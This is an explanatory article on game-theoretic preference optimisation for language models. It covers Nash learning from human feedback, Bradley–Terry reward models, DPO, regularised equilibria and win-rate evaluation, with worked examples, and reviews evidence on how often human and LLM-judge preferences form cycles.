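# Game-theoretic preference optimisation for language models: the two-player game, reward models and win-rate evaluation

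## What does training on preferences involve?

Game-theoretic preference optimisation is a family of methods for training language models on judgements of which of two responses is better. The methods treat training as a game in which two players, each a language model, respond to the same prompt. A player's payoff is the probability that people, or a substitute for human judges, prefer its response. The methods grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), an older and far more common method that turns the same judgements into a score and trains the model to raise it.

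Developers train a language model on preferences late in its development. They first train a network to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of documents. This makes it good at continuing text but poor at answering questions. Given "What is the capital of France?", it may continue with more questions about capitals. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook last revised in November 2026, Lambert (2025) divides the later training into imitation of good answers, training on preferences, and reinforcement learning on problems such as mathematics, where a program can check the result. Most of the new ideas now concern these checkable problems. But nobody can write a program that checks whether a condolence letter has the right tone, so developers still ask somebody to compare answers for qualities like this.

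### A language model as a policy

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far, and the software draws one of them. Multiplying these probabilities together gives the probability of the whole response. For a prompt x and a response y of m tokens:

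π(y|x) = π(y₁|x) × π(y₂|x, y₁) × … × π(yₘ|x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

In reinforcement learning, a policy, written π, is a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) treats the prompt as the situation and the entire response as the action. The same prompt can produce different responses because the policy is a probability distribution over possible responses, and training changes that distribution.

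### Collecting a comparison

Each item of preference data consists of a prompt, two responses, and a record of which response a labeller chose. In an example from Zeng and colleagues, a student asks how to reply to a professor's email about a late assignment. One response is a polite apology with a new deadline, and the other is advice to say they were busy and let the professor deal with it. The labeller picks the first. The choice is relative, so a model can learn from it even if both responses are correct or both are wrong, as Lambert points out.

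The best-documented early case is InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose methods ChatGPT inherited. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors to rank between four and nine responses to each prompt. Each ranking was split into pairs, so four responses gave six comparisons and nine gave 36. Contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. A different contractor would therefore have chosen differently in more than a quarter of the comparisons, so a single label is weak evidence of what people in general prefer.

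The chooser can also be a language model, called an LLM judge, which receives the prompt, both responses and an instruction to choose between them. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the Nash approach to preference training, suggests wording along the lines of "Given x, which answer do you prefer", followed by the two answers. The main advantage of an LLM judge is cost. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human comparison costs around a dollar or more, sometimes over ten dollars, while an AI comparison costs less than a cent. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but not very biased, while AI labels are consistent but biased. Over many thousands of labels, noise tends to average out but bias does not.

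### From choices to scores

Because labellers disagree, it makes sense to express preferences as probabilities. The preference function P(y ≻ y'|x) is the probability that response y beats response y' for prompt x, which Munos and colleagues interpret as the chance that a randomly chosen human prefers y. The definition requires only that P(y ≻ y'|x) = 1 − P(y' ≻ y|x), so a response has a probability of one half against itself. A value of 0.7 might mean that 70% of people firmly prefer y, or that everyone is unsure and picks y seven times in ten.

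A prompt with 1,000 candidate responses has almost half a million such probabilities, far too many to collect. RLHF gets by with a simplifying assumption from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each response a single score r and lets the preference depend only on the difference between two scores:

P(y ≻ y'|x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y')), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here σ is the logistic function. Equal scores give a preference probability of 0.5, a lead of one point gives 0.73, and a lead of three points gives 0.95. For 1,000 responses, the model needs only 1,000 scores instead of half a million pairwise probabilities.

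Under the Bradley–Terry model, the comparisons can no longer vary independently. *Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025) gives an example in which A beats B with probability 0.6 and B beats C with probability 0.7, so A must beat C with probability of about 0.778 under the model. A's odds against B are 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and B's odds against C are 0.7/0.3 ≈ 2.33. Score differences add, so the odds multiply, which makes A's odds against C 3.5 and the probability 3.5/4.5 ≈ 0.778. People might prefer A to C 60% of the time, or 90%, or even less than half the time if their preferences run in a cycle. No set of Bradley–Terry scores can match any of those figures as well as the first two probabilities.

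In RLHF the scores come from a reward model, a neural network that reads a prompt and one response and outputs a number. Developers usually build it from a language model by fitting a new final layer that produces a single value. They then adjust it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For a chosen response y_w and a rejected response y_l, training minimises

−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

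This loss is about 0.13 if the reward model scores the chosen response two points above the rejected one, and about 2.13 if it scores it two points below. The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding ten to every score for a given prompt would not change the loss.

### The RLHF objective

Once the reward model exists, developers train the policy π to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

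The first term is the expected reward. The policy responds to prompts drawn from a large collection, the reward model scores each response, and the scores are averaged over many samples. Because the responses come from the policy, they change during training and may drift away from anything the labellers saw.

The second term, the KL penalty, limits that drift. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The reference policy π_ref is normally the model at the start of this stage of training. Averaging log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] over responses sampled from the current policy gives an estimate of the divergence. It is zero when the two policies are identical and large when the current policy often produces responses that the reference policy would almost never produce.

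The number β sets how strongly the penalty for drifting from the reference policy counts against the reward. Suppose training has made a response ten times as likely as it was under the reference policy. The log ratio is then about 2.3, so with β = 0.1 the penalty subtracts about 0.23 from that response's reward.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on responses similar to those it learned from, so a policy that produces very different responses may get high scores for bad text. Without the penalty, the policy can also end up producing only a few high-scoring answers.

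On paper, the objective has an exact solution:

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The best policy multiplies each reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. Z(x) is the sum of those products over all possible responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. For example, if a prompt has only two possible responses, each at 50% under the reference policy, and one scores a single point higher, the better response rises to 73% with β = 1. Weakening the penalty raises this to 88% with β = 0.5 and 99.995% with β = 0.1.

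A real prompt has too many possible responses for anyone to compute Z(x), so developers approximate the solution by trial and error. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm raises the probability of those that scored well. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues used the proximal policy optimisation (PPO) algorithm. The procedure takes a lot of compute because it involves training several large networks and generating new text throughout.

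### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov and colleagues removed the separate reward model by running that exact solution backwards. If the reward determines the best policy, then the policy also determines the reward, up to a constant for each prompt. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(x, y) = β log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x). The troublesome Z(x) is still there, but it is the same for every response to a given prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so Z(x) cancels. That leaves a formula for the probability of each recorded choice that contains only the policy and the reference policy. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on this formula, minimising

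−log σ(β log[π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)])

which is the reward model's loss with a log ratio in place of each score. An update makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely, and it pushes hardest on the pairs that the policy currently has the wrong way round. Training can run on a fixed file of comparisons, with no new text and no reinforcement learning loop. DPO does keep the Bradley–Terry assumption, though, because the derivation depends on it.

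### Win rates

Researchers usually evaluate a policy trained this way by its win rate against another model, which is the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers the policy's response. In terms of the preference function, the win rate is the average of P(y ≻ y'|x) over a set of prompts, where y comes from the policy and y' from the other model. If there are no ties, two models' win rates against each other add up to 100%, and a model scores 50% against itself.

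A win rate is hard to interpret unless the opponent is named. In the evaluations by Ouyang and colleagues, labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3, its untuned predecessor, 85% of the time. They preferred the same InstructGPT model only 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included a few worked examples.

Many published results use AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark with 805 fixed prompts. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo is both the opponent and the judge (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024, *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*). A score of 30% means that, on average, the judge gives the tested model's response a 30% chance of being the better one. A second figure, the length-controlled (LC) win rate, estimates what the score would be if both responses had the same length.

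### Constant-sum games and equilibrium

The last piece of background is an idea from game theory, the constant-sum game. Rock-paper-scissors is one if the winner of a round gets one point, the loser gets nothing, and each player gets half a point for a tie. The two payoffs always add up to one, so whatever one player gains, the other loses. The preference probabilities P(y ≻ y'|x) and P(y' ≻ y|x) also add up to one.

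In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always throws the same sign will lose to anyone who notices. A mixed strategy avoids this by giving each sign a probability and drawing at random. A policy already has this form, with responses in place of hand signs. But some mixtures can still be exploited. Suppose a win earns one point and a tie half a point, and a player throws rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. An opponent who always throws paper beats the rocks, ties with the papers and loses to the scissors, for an average of 0.5 + 0.125 + 0 = 0.625 points a round. Against a player who throws each sign a third of the time, every reply or mixture of replies earns exactly half a point on average.

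When both players use the one-third mixture, they are at a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither can gain by changing strategy alone. The minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928, guarantees that every two-player constant-sum game with a finite number of options has such an equilibrium, provided that the players may randomise. The one-third mixture protects a player from losing on average, but it does not exploit an opponent's mistakes. It averages half a point a round whether the opponent is the best player in the world or someone who always throws rock, whom a player throwing only paper would beat in every round.

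## How does preference optimisation become a two-player game?

RLHF turns comparisons into scores to give training a number to maximise. Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), which Munos and colleagues introduced, skips the scores and maximises the probability that the policy's response wins a comparison. That probability depends on the opponent, so the choice of opponent affects what training produces. In NLHF, the opponent is a second policy, chosen to do as well as possible against the first.

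### The objective

Each round of the game starts with a prompt x drawn from a large collection. Policy π writes a response y, policy π' writes a response y', and the preference function gives the probability that y beats y'. Averaging over prompts and responses gives the preference between the two policies:

P(π ≻ π') = E[P(y ≻ y'|x)]

This is the win rate of π against π'. The first player's payoff is P(π ≻ π') and the second player's is P(π' ≻ π). NLHF looks for the policy

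π* = arg max_π min_π' P(π ≻ π')

The inner minimum is π's win rate against its strongest opponent, and the outer maximum selects the π for which that win rate is highest. A policy that wins 90% of comparisons against most opponents but only 30% against its strongest opponent therefore scores 30%.

The objective keeps the minimum because a model trained against one fixed opponent may lose to others, even though training that way would be simpler. If the opponent always writes y', the model only has to learn a response that beats y', and some third response may beat that one.

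The game is constant-sum, because the two preference probabilities for any pair of responses add up to one. It is also symmetric, since both players choose from the same set of policies and swapping the policies swaps the payoffs.

Zhang and Ranganath question whether the raw probability is the only sensible payoff. Each player's payoff could instead be the logarithm of its win probability, which would penalise lopsided losses more heavily. The payoffs would then no longer have a constant sum. They would total −1.39 for a 50–50 split and −2.41 for a 90–10 split. Zhang and Ranganath argue that matching people's preferences need not be a contest in which one side's gain is the other's loss. That seems right, but the main guarantee of NLHF depends on the constant sum.

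### Why no policy beats the equilibrium more than half the time

If responses have a maximum length, there are finitely many of them, so von Neumann's minimax theorem applies. It implies that if both players play optimally, the result is the same whichever player commits to a policy first.

Because the game is symmetric, its value is one half. If the first player commits to a policy first, the second can copy it and score one half, so the first cannot guarantee more than one half. If the second player commits first, the first can copy that policy, so the second cannot hold the first player's score below one half. The theorem makes these two values equal, so both must be one half.

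There must then be a policy π* with P(π* ≻ π') ≥ 1/2 for every policy π'. Since the payoffs add up to one, no opponent beats π* more than half the time. When both players use π*, each scores one half and neither can gain by switching, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium. Because both players can use the same policy, developers have a single model to deploy.

The guarantee holds only on average, so an equilibrium policy can lose badly on some prompts if it makes up for those losses on others. The guarantee is also relative to the other policies, and an equilibrium policy can be unbeaten because they are poor.

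### The minimax winner

The same idea appeared in voting theory decades earlier. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) uses the voting-theory name, the minimax winner, and traces the idea to Kreweras (1965), Simpson (1969), Kramer (1973) and Fishburn (1984). In preference optimisation, the annotators are the voters and the responses are the candidates. The minimax winner is a lottery over candidates that no other lottery beats more than half the time. Voting theorists also call it a maximal lottery.

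Randomising helps when no option is clearly best. An older rule, named after Arthur Copeland, picks the option that beats the most rivals. Swamy and colleagues give an example with four options, two of which tie under this rule, and choosing either could leave half of the population dissatisfied. The minimax winner gives three of the four options a probability of one third each.

In other cases the lottery contains a single candidate. A Condorcet winner is a response that a majority prefers to each of the others. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) proved in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, when no two responses tie, the equilibrium policy always writes a given response if and only if it is a Condorcet winner. The policy can therefore write a single response even when others form a cycle. In one of their examples, three responses form a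 cycle but a fourth beats them with probabilities of 0.53, 0.52 and 0.51, so the equilibrium policy always writes the fourth.

### An example with three responses

Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, compare training methods on a population with three types of annotator. Suppose there is one prompt with three possible responses, and the annotators divide as follows:

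- 45% rank A first, B second and C third
- 30% rank B first, C second and A third
- 25% rank C first, A second and B third

Each annotator has a consistent ranking. The first and third groups place A above B, so A beats B 45% + 25% = 70% of the time. The other pairs work the same way. Each row below gives one response's probability of winning against the response in each column.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C |
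|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| C | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

When response A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, there is no Condorcet winner. A policy that always writes the same response loses to an opponent that always writes the one that beats it, so the equilibrium has to be a mixture. Liu and colleagues show that in such a three-way cycle, the equilibrium gives all three responses some probability.

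To find the mixture, it is enough to know that no response can score more than one half against the equilibrium policy. If one did, an opponent could beat the policy by writing that response every time. The policy scores exactly one half against itself, and this score is an average over the responses it uses. Since none of them can score above one half, each must score exactly one half.

It is easier to work with margins, meaning how far each win probability lies above or below one half. A's margin over B is 0.20, B's margin over C is 0.25, and C's margin over A is 0.05. Write a, b and c for the probabilities of the three responses. For each response to score exactly one half, its average margin must be zero:

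- For A: 0.20b − 0.05c = 0, so c = 4b
- For B: 0.25c − 0.20a = 0, so a = 1.25c = 5b
- For C: 0.05a − 0.25b = 0, which again gives a = 5b

The probabilities must add up to one, so 5b + b + 4b = 1 and b = 0.10. The equilibrium policy writes A half the time, B a tenth of the time and C two fifths of the time. A direct check against the table confirms it:

- A scores 0.50 × 0.50 + 0.10 × 0.70 + 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.25 + 0.07 + 0.18 = 0.50
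- B scores 0.50 × 0.30 + 0.10 × 0.50 + 0.40 × 0.75 = 0.15 + 0.05 + 0.30 = 0.50
- C scores 0.50 × 0.55 + 0.10 × 0.25 + 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.275 + 0.025 + 0.20 = 0.50

An opponent that mixes the three responses gets an average of these scores, which is also 0.50, so every opponent ties with this policy.

Each response's share is proportional to the margin between the other two. A gets half because B beats C by a wide margin, and B gets only a tenth because C barely beats A. This is an unintuitive way to split the responses according to what people like, because the rule comes entirely from the requirement that no opponent can gain an advantage.

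The policy also relies on its response staying hidden until the opponent's is chosen. If the policy's response is A and this is revealed first, the opponent can answer with C and win 55% of the time. Pásztor and colleagues argue that random answers are undesirable where consistency matters, and instead study a game in which the players take turns.

### What reward maximisation does with the same annotators

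No three scores can reproduce this cycle, so a reward model has to compromise, and the compromise depends on the pairs that annotators saw.

Suppose they compared all pairs equally often. Munos and colleagues prove that the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores reproduce each response's average win rate against the responses that supplied the comparisons, even when they misstate the win rates for individual pairs. If each response counts as winning half the time against itself, the averages here are 0.55 for A, 0.52 for B and 0.43 for C, so A receives the highest score. The fitted scores are about 0.20, 0.07 and −0.27, which imply that A beats C 62% of the time, when it actually does so only 45% of the time.

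Without a KL penalty, the policy that maximises reward then always writes A, and an opponent that always writes C beats it 55% of the time. With the penalty, the policy mixes the responses, but in the wrong proportions. At the equilibrium, C is four times as likely as B. If the reference policy gives each response a probability of one third, the RLHF solution makes B more likely than C however strong the penalty is, because B has the higher score.

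Now suppose the data contain only B–C and C–A comparisons, in which B beats C 75% of the time and C beats A 55% of the time. Because these comparisons form a chain, a Bradley–Terry model can fit both exactly. It ranks the responses B, C, A and predicts that B would beat A 79% of the time, but the real figure is 30%. Reward maximisation now always produces B, although the annotators' preferences have not changed. The equilibrium would not change either, but computing it requires the A–B preference, which a game-based method would have to collect or estimate because it is missing from this dataset.

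Small changes in the population can have a similar effect. If five percentage points of the annotators move from the first group to the second, making the split 40/35/25, and all pairs are compared equally often, B's average win rate overtakes A's, by 0.53 to 0.52. The reward solution then jumps from always writing A to always writing B. The equilibrium probabilities change more gradually, from 0.50, 0.10 and 0.40 to 0.50, 0.20 and 0.30. Munos and colleagues find the same contrast with a different population, and consider the smoother response an advantage of NLHF.

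### When the game and the reward agree

The example violates the Bradley–Terry assumption. When the assumption holds, the game and reward maximisation have the same solution. Let y* be the response with the highest score. For any opposing response z, the probability σ(r(y*) − r(z)) is at least as large as σ(r(y) − r(z)) for every other y, because σ is increasing. Always writing y* therefore maximises the reward and is the best reply to every opponent, so no policy beats it more than half the time. Zhang and Ranganath prove the general version: under Bradley–Terry, maximising the win rate against any opponent leads to the same solution, even if the win probabilities are first transformed by any increasing function. Swamy and colleagues also note that when a reward explains the preferences, the minimax winner matches the best policy for that reward.

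This agreement holds only if the policy can assign any probabilities to the responses. Munos and colleagues construct a case with three responses whose true scores are 0, log 9 ≈ 2.20 and log 2 ≈ 0.69. They allow only policies that write the first response exactly twice as often as the second. A policy that writes the first two responses with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3 earns an average reward of 0.73, while always writing the third earns 0.69, so maximising reward selects the mixture. Yet the third response beats the mixture with probability 50/99.

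The two objectives disagree because a very high score adds a lot to the average reward but much less to the probability of winning, which can never exceed one. Nearly all preference training includes a KL penalty, which restricts the policy more softly but can cause the same disagreement.

### The regularised game

Munos and colleagues add the penalty partly because a preference function, like a reward model, may be accurate only on familiar responses, and partly because developers may want to stay close to a model they know to be safe. Using β for the strength of the penalty, as in RLHF, the first player's payoff becomes

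P_β(π ≻ π') = P(π ≻ π') − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) + β · KL(π' ‖ π_ref)

Each player's payoff falls with its own distance from the reference policy, and the other player's payoff rises by the same amount, so the two payoffs still add up to one.

Munos and colleagues prove that the regularised game always has exactly one equilibrium, whereas the original game may have many. If annotators were indifferent between all responses, for example, every policy would be an equilibrium of the original game, but only the reference policy would be an equilibrium of the regularised one. The equilibrium is unique because the penalty leaves each player with a single best reply to any opponent. In a constant-sum game, two different equilibrium policies would both be best replies to the same opponent, so there cannot be two.

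For a given prompt, the equilibrium satisfies an equation that Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025) set out in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(P(y ≻ π*)/β) / Z

Here P(y ≻ π*) is the probability that y beats a response drawn from π*, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. The equation looks like the exact solution of the RLHF objective, with a win rate in place of the reward. But π* appears on both sides, so the equation does not give π* directly, and algorithms have to approach it by repeated updates. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) points out that economists call this a quantal response equilibrium, in which players choose better options more often, but not always.

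Solving the equation for the 45/30/25 population shows how the penalty moves the equilibrium. The reference policy gives each response a probability of one third. The last column gives the highest win rate any opponent can achieve against the equilibrium policy.

| Penalty β | A | B | C | Best opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 55.2% |
| 0.1 | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 53.6% |
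| 0.01 | 0.52 | 0.11 | 0.37 | 50.3% |
| None | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 50.0% |

With a strong penalty the policy barely leaves the reference, and an opponent that always writes A beats it 55% of the time. So the regularised equilibrium loses the property that made the original attractive. What remains is a weaker guarantee. Since no opponent can have a penalised payoff above one half, rearranging the formula gives

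P(π' ≻ π*) ≤ 1/2 + β · [KL(π' ‖ π_ref) − KL(π* ‖ π_ref)]

An opponent can beat the regularised equilibrium more than half the time only if it is further from the reference policy than the equilibrium is. If the reference policy gives a response zero probability, so does the equilibrium, no matter how much people would like that response.

A small enough penalty brings the two equilibria close together. Zhou and colleagues prove that with n possible responses, all equally likely under the reference policy, setting β = ε/(4 log n) limits the total that the two players could gain by switching strategies to ε. For ε = 0.02, which caps any opponent's win rate at 51%, the formula gives a β of about 0.005 with three responses. It gives about 0.000004 for a language model that writes 100-token responses from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. In their main comparison of training methods, Pásztor and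 colleagues tried penalties from 0.001 to 0.1.

The formula gives a penalty that is guaranteed to be small enough, but larger penalties may also work. It does not guarantee that a language model trained with an ordinary penalty ends up near the original equilibrium. Theorists often aim for the regularised equilibrium anyway. *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (2026) does so on the grounds that a Condorcet winner may not exist.

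## Do preferences really form cycles?

If people's preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model, the game and reward maximisation lead to the same policy, so there is no benefit to the extra work of solving the game. The two differ most when preferences form a cycle, as in the 45/30/25 population. That population is invented, so it is not evidence of how common cycles are.

### Where cycles come from

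A single person can have cyclic preferences. Suppose a labeller judges responses on accuracy, brevity and tone, and always picks the response that is better on at least two of the three. If three responses rank A > B > C on accuracy, B > C > A on brevity and C > A > B on tone, the labeller picks A over B, B over C and C over A. The rule is sensible, but no set of scores for A, B and C fits all three choices.

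A group's preferences can also form a cycle when each person's own preferences are consistent, as in the 45/30/25 population. Voting theorists call this the Condorcet paradox. It matters most for NLHF, because its preference function is an average over a population.

Other cycles are artefacts of measurement. If a judge cannot tell three responses apart and guesses on each pair, two of the eight equally likely outcomes are cycles, so a quarter of such triples cycle by chance. Position bias can produce cycles without any randomness. A judge that always picks the first response creates a cycle if it sees A before B, B before C, and C before A. Training towards the equilibrium of such a judge's preferences would make the policy randomise between responses because of the judge's errors.

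### The probability of a cycle

Liu and colleagues ask when scores can agree with the majority on every pair, ignoring the exact probabilities. If no pair is tied, such scores exist if and only if the majority preferences contain no cycle. Any longer cycle then implies a cycle of three, so checking triples is enough.

Their theorem covers a panel of at least three labellers, each of whom ranks the same n responses without ties. The probability that the panel's majorities contain a cycle is at least

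1 − c₁ · e^(−c₂n)

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The chance of avoiding a cycle therefore shrinks exponentially as responses are added.

Liu and colleagues prove this under each of two assumptions about how labellers form their rankings. Under "impartial culture", each labeller independently draws a ranking, and all rankings are equally likely. The Luce model gives each response a positive weight, so some can be better than others. A labeller fills the ranking from the top, drawing each time from the remaining responses with probability proportional to their weights. The proof requires the weights to stay between two fixed positive limits, however many responses there are.

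A panel of three labellers under impartial culture shows why the probability of a cycle approaches one as the number of responses grows. The panel can rank three responses in 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 ways, and 12 of these, or 1 in 18, give a cycle. If a larger set of n responses is divided into separate groups of three, the groups are independent, so the chance that none contains a cycle is (17/18)^(n/3). The probability of at least one cycle is then at least about 44% for 30 responses, 85% for 99 and 99.7% for 300, even without counting cycles that cross groups.

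A language model can write far more than 300 responses to a prompt. Even if there is a cycle somewhere among them, most triples can still be consistent, and in this example 17 out of 18 are, on average. A cycle among mediocre responses also doesn't change the equilibrium if a Condorcet winner beats them all. Liu and colleagues prove that the probability of a Condorcet winner goes to zero too, but much more slowly. It falls roughly as 1/√n with three labellers, and the rate approaches 1/n with larger panels.

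Impartial culture is also unrealistic, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. It implies that a labeller is as likely to prefer gibberish to a correct answer as the reverse.

The Luce model is more plausible, but its cycles come from chance in small panels, whereas NLHF is motivated by cycles in the population's preferences. Under this model, a random labeller ranks A above B with probability λ_A/(λ_A + λ_B), which is the Bradley–Terry formula with log λ as the score, so preferences across the whole population never cycle. A small panel can still produce a cycle because its majority sometimes favours the weaker response. For a fixed set of responses with different weights, a large enough panel would almost always remove these cycles. The theorem shows that a panel of fixed size will almost certainly produce a cycle if it ranks enough responses, but it does not show that the population's preferences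 are cyclic. Cycles in the population would require more structured disagreement, such as groups with opposing tastes.

Liu and colleagues also simulated whole populations. They randomly drew the share of people holding each of the six possible rankings of three responses, and about 6% of the resulting populations had a cycle. Real populations may be nothing like random draws, so the 6% figure does not estimate how often people's preferences cycle.

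### Cycle rates in LLM judges

Most measurements come from LLM judges, which can easily compare every pair in a triple. The measured cycle rates range from zero to about 15%, and much of the variation seems to come from how researchers handle close comparisons and position bias.

*LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) reports the highest rates, from a test of three judges on long answers to questions. The violation rate was 4.7% for OpenAI's GPT-4o, 12.2% for Meta's Llama 4 Scout and 15.3% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. These rates leave out triples in which one answer has already won both of its comparisons, since the remaining comparison cannot create a cycle. As a share of all triples, they would be lower. Swapping the order of the answers lowered the accuracy of Llama 4 and Gemini by about two percentage points but changed GPT-4o's by only half a point, so position bias may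 explain some of the gap between the judges.

In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) varied the order of responses to reduce this bias. They found intransitive choices in 10.8% of samples with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 judge and 7.6% with a 70-billion-parameter judge.

Cycles almost disappear when only verdicts that stay the same in both orders are counted. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four judges compare summaries of 200 news articles. Swapping the order changed the preferred summary in between 24% and 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the layout of the prompt. Among triples in which all three verdicts stayed the same after the swap, at most 1.7% were cycles, and half of the eight combinations of judge and layout had none. In the worst cases, though, only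 117 to 161 of the 800 triples passed this filter. Zarei and colleagues note that finding no cycles in 117 triples is compatible with a true rate of about 2.5%. The filter also removes close comparisons, where real cycles with narrow majorities would be hardest to tell from noise.

*Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) kept those comparisons but counted a verdict as a tie if it changed with the order. They tested six small models on school reading passages and on student essays, and found a strict cycle rate of 0.0% in all 12 combinations of model and dataset. The most common inconsistency was a judge that tied A with B and B with C but preferred A to C. A single score for each response can explain this. If a judge detects only gaps of at least one point, responses with scores of 2, 1.2 and 0.4 produce that pattern.

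Cycles can also be rare without such a filter. In *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), a model judge compared every pair among 80 responses from a political science study. Of the 82,160 possible triples, 639 (about 0.8%) were cycles. Random guessing would have produced about 20,500.

More capable models may also be more consistent. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, asked 20 models which of two Quora-style questions they would rather answer, and then had them answer it. Models with higher scores on a general capability index cycled less often, with a correlation of −0.67. That figure includes cycles caused by position bias, which was large in several models. Without the six most biased models, the correlation weakened to −0.60 and the rank correlation was only −0.43, which could easily be chance with 14 models. On a second set of tasks, taken from real occupations, the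 correlation without the most biased models was only −0.25. Wang and colleagues prefer the unfiltered figures because they consider a model that cycles incoherent whatever the cause. That is reasonable for their purpose, but a developer collecting preference data can reduce position bias by asking in both orders. Choosing a question to answer is also a different task from judging which of two answers is better.

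### Systematic inconsistency

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested whether the preferences of seven open language models satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. Under this condition, if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A's win rate against C is at least as high as the larger of those two win rates. Any statistical model that gives each item one score and adds independent random noise meets the condition. The language models compared 50 items in each of four sets many times, in both orders and with several wordings. They violated the condition more than such noise could explain, even with order and wording held fixed.

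Preferences can break the condition without forming a cycle. If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 65% of the time, the condition fails if A beats C only 60% of the time. The average excess was also small in many cases, ranging from 0.0002 to about 0.09 on the probability scale. But some violations were real cycles. In dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should hit, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b chose to hit a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

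Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model switches between several internally consistent rankings, much like a population with several groups. A mixture of rankings often predicted unseen choices better than a single ranking did. However, the rankings need not represent different values, because a systematic inconsistency can also be a mistake. When DeepSeek-R1 14B was asked which of two US cities has more people, Denver came third in some of its inferred rankings and 41st in the main one. Denver is actually 19th.

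### Human data

Few studies have measured cycles in human comparisons of language model responses. Jahan and colleagues assembled 1.3 million human choices but tested only the LLM judges for cycles. The way developers collect data can also hide cycles. InstructGPT's contractors ranked sets of responses, and a ranking cannot contain a cycle, even if the same person would have produced one when judging the pairs separately.

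Finding cycles in a population's preferences takes many labels. To distinguish a 55% majority from an even split with reasonable confidence, researchers need about 400 people to judge the same pair. A triple contains three pairs, so it needs about 1,200 judgements, which would cost about $1,200 at Lambert's estimate of around a dollar per comparison.

There is indirect evidence that the conditions for cycles exist. Chawla and colleagues fitted their mixture to human votes on the self-driving car dilemmas and found three rankings. The largest, with 59% of the weight, favoured children and pregnant women, while the second, with 26%, favoured high-status people such as doctors and executives. Groups that disagree this sharply could produce a cycle, but Chawla and colleagues do not report how often the human majorities formed one. Liu and colleagues cite a cycle that Kurrild-Klitgaard documented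 in a large electorate in 2001. Neither case involves people choosing between answers from a language model.

### Cycles built for experiments

In *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) constructed preference cycles from UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which each prompt has four responses with separate ratings on several qualities. They used these ratings to form cycles among three responses, in some cases adding a fourth that beat the rest. Preference models designed to represent cycles could learn these patterns almost perfectly if they had enough internal dimensions, whereas a Bradley–Terry model can get at most two of the three comparisons in a cycle right.

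This shows what each kind of model can represent, but it isn't evidence of how common cycles are in natural preferences, because the researchers chose how many to include.

On ordinary data the advantage was much smaller. Huang and colleagues trained several preference models from Llama 3.1 8B and tested them on RewardBench 2, where the task is to pick the best of four responses. The Bradley–Terry model scored 70.10%, the best purely cyclic model 70.08%, and a hybrid of the two 70.95%. Picking the best response is a weak test for cycles, but these scores give little reason to think that the Bradley–Terry model lost much accuracy by being unable to represent them.

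### Is a single score good enough?

The stricter tests of LLM judges support the view that a scalar reward is adequate. Few cycles remain under these tests, and most of the inconsistency is in close comparisons, where errors matter little. Brocai and Becker point out that, under Bradley–Terry, reversing a verdict changes the log-likelihood of the data by the gap between the two scores, which is almost zero for a close pair. The effect on the game is similarly small. If no opponent beats the highest-scoring response more than 51% of the time, switching to the equilibrium raises the policy's worst win rate only from 49% to 50%.

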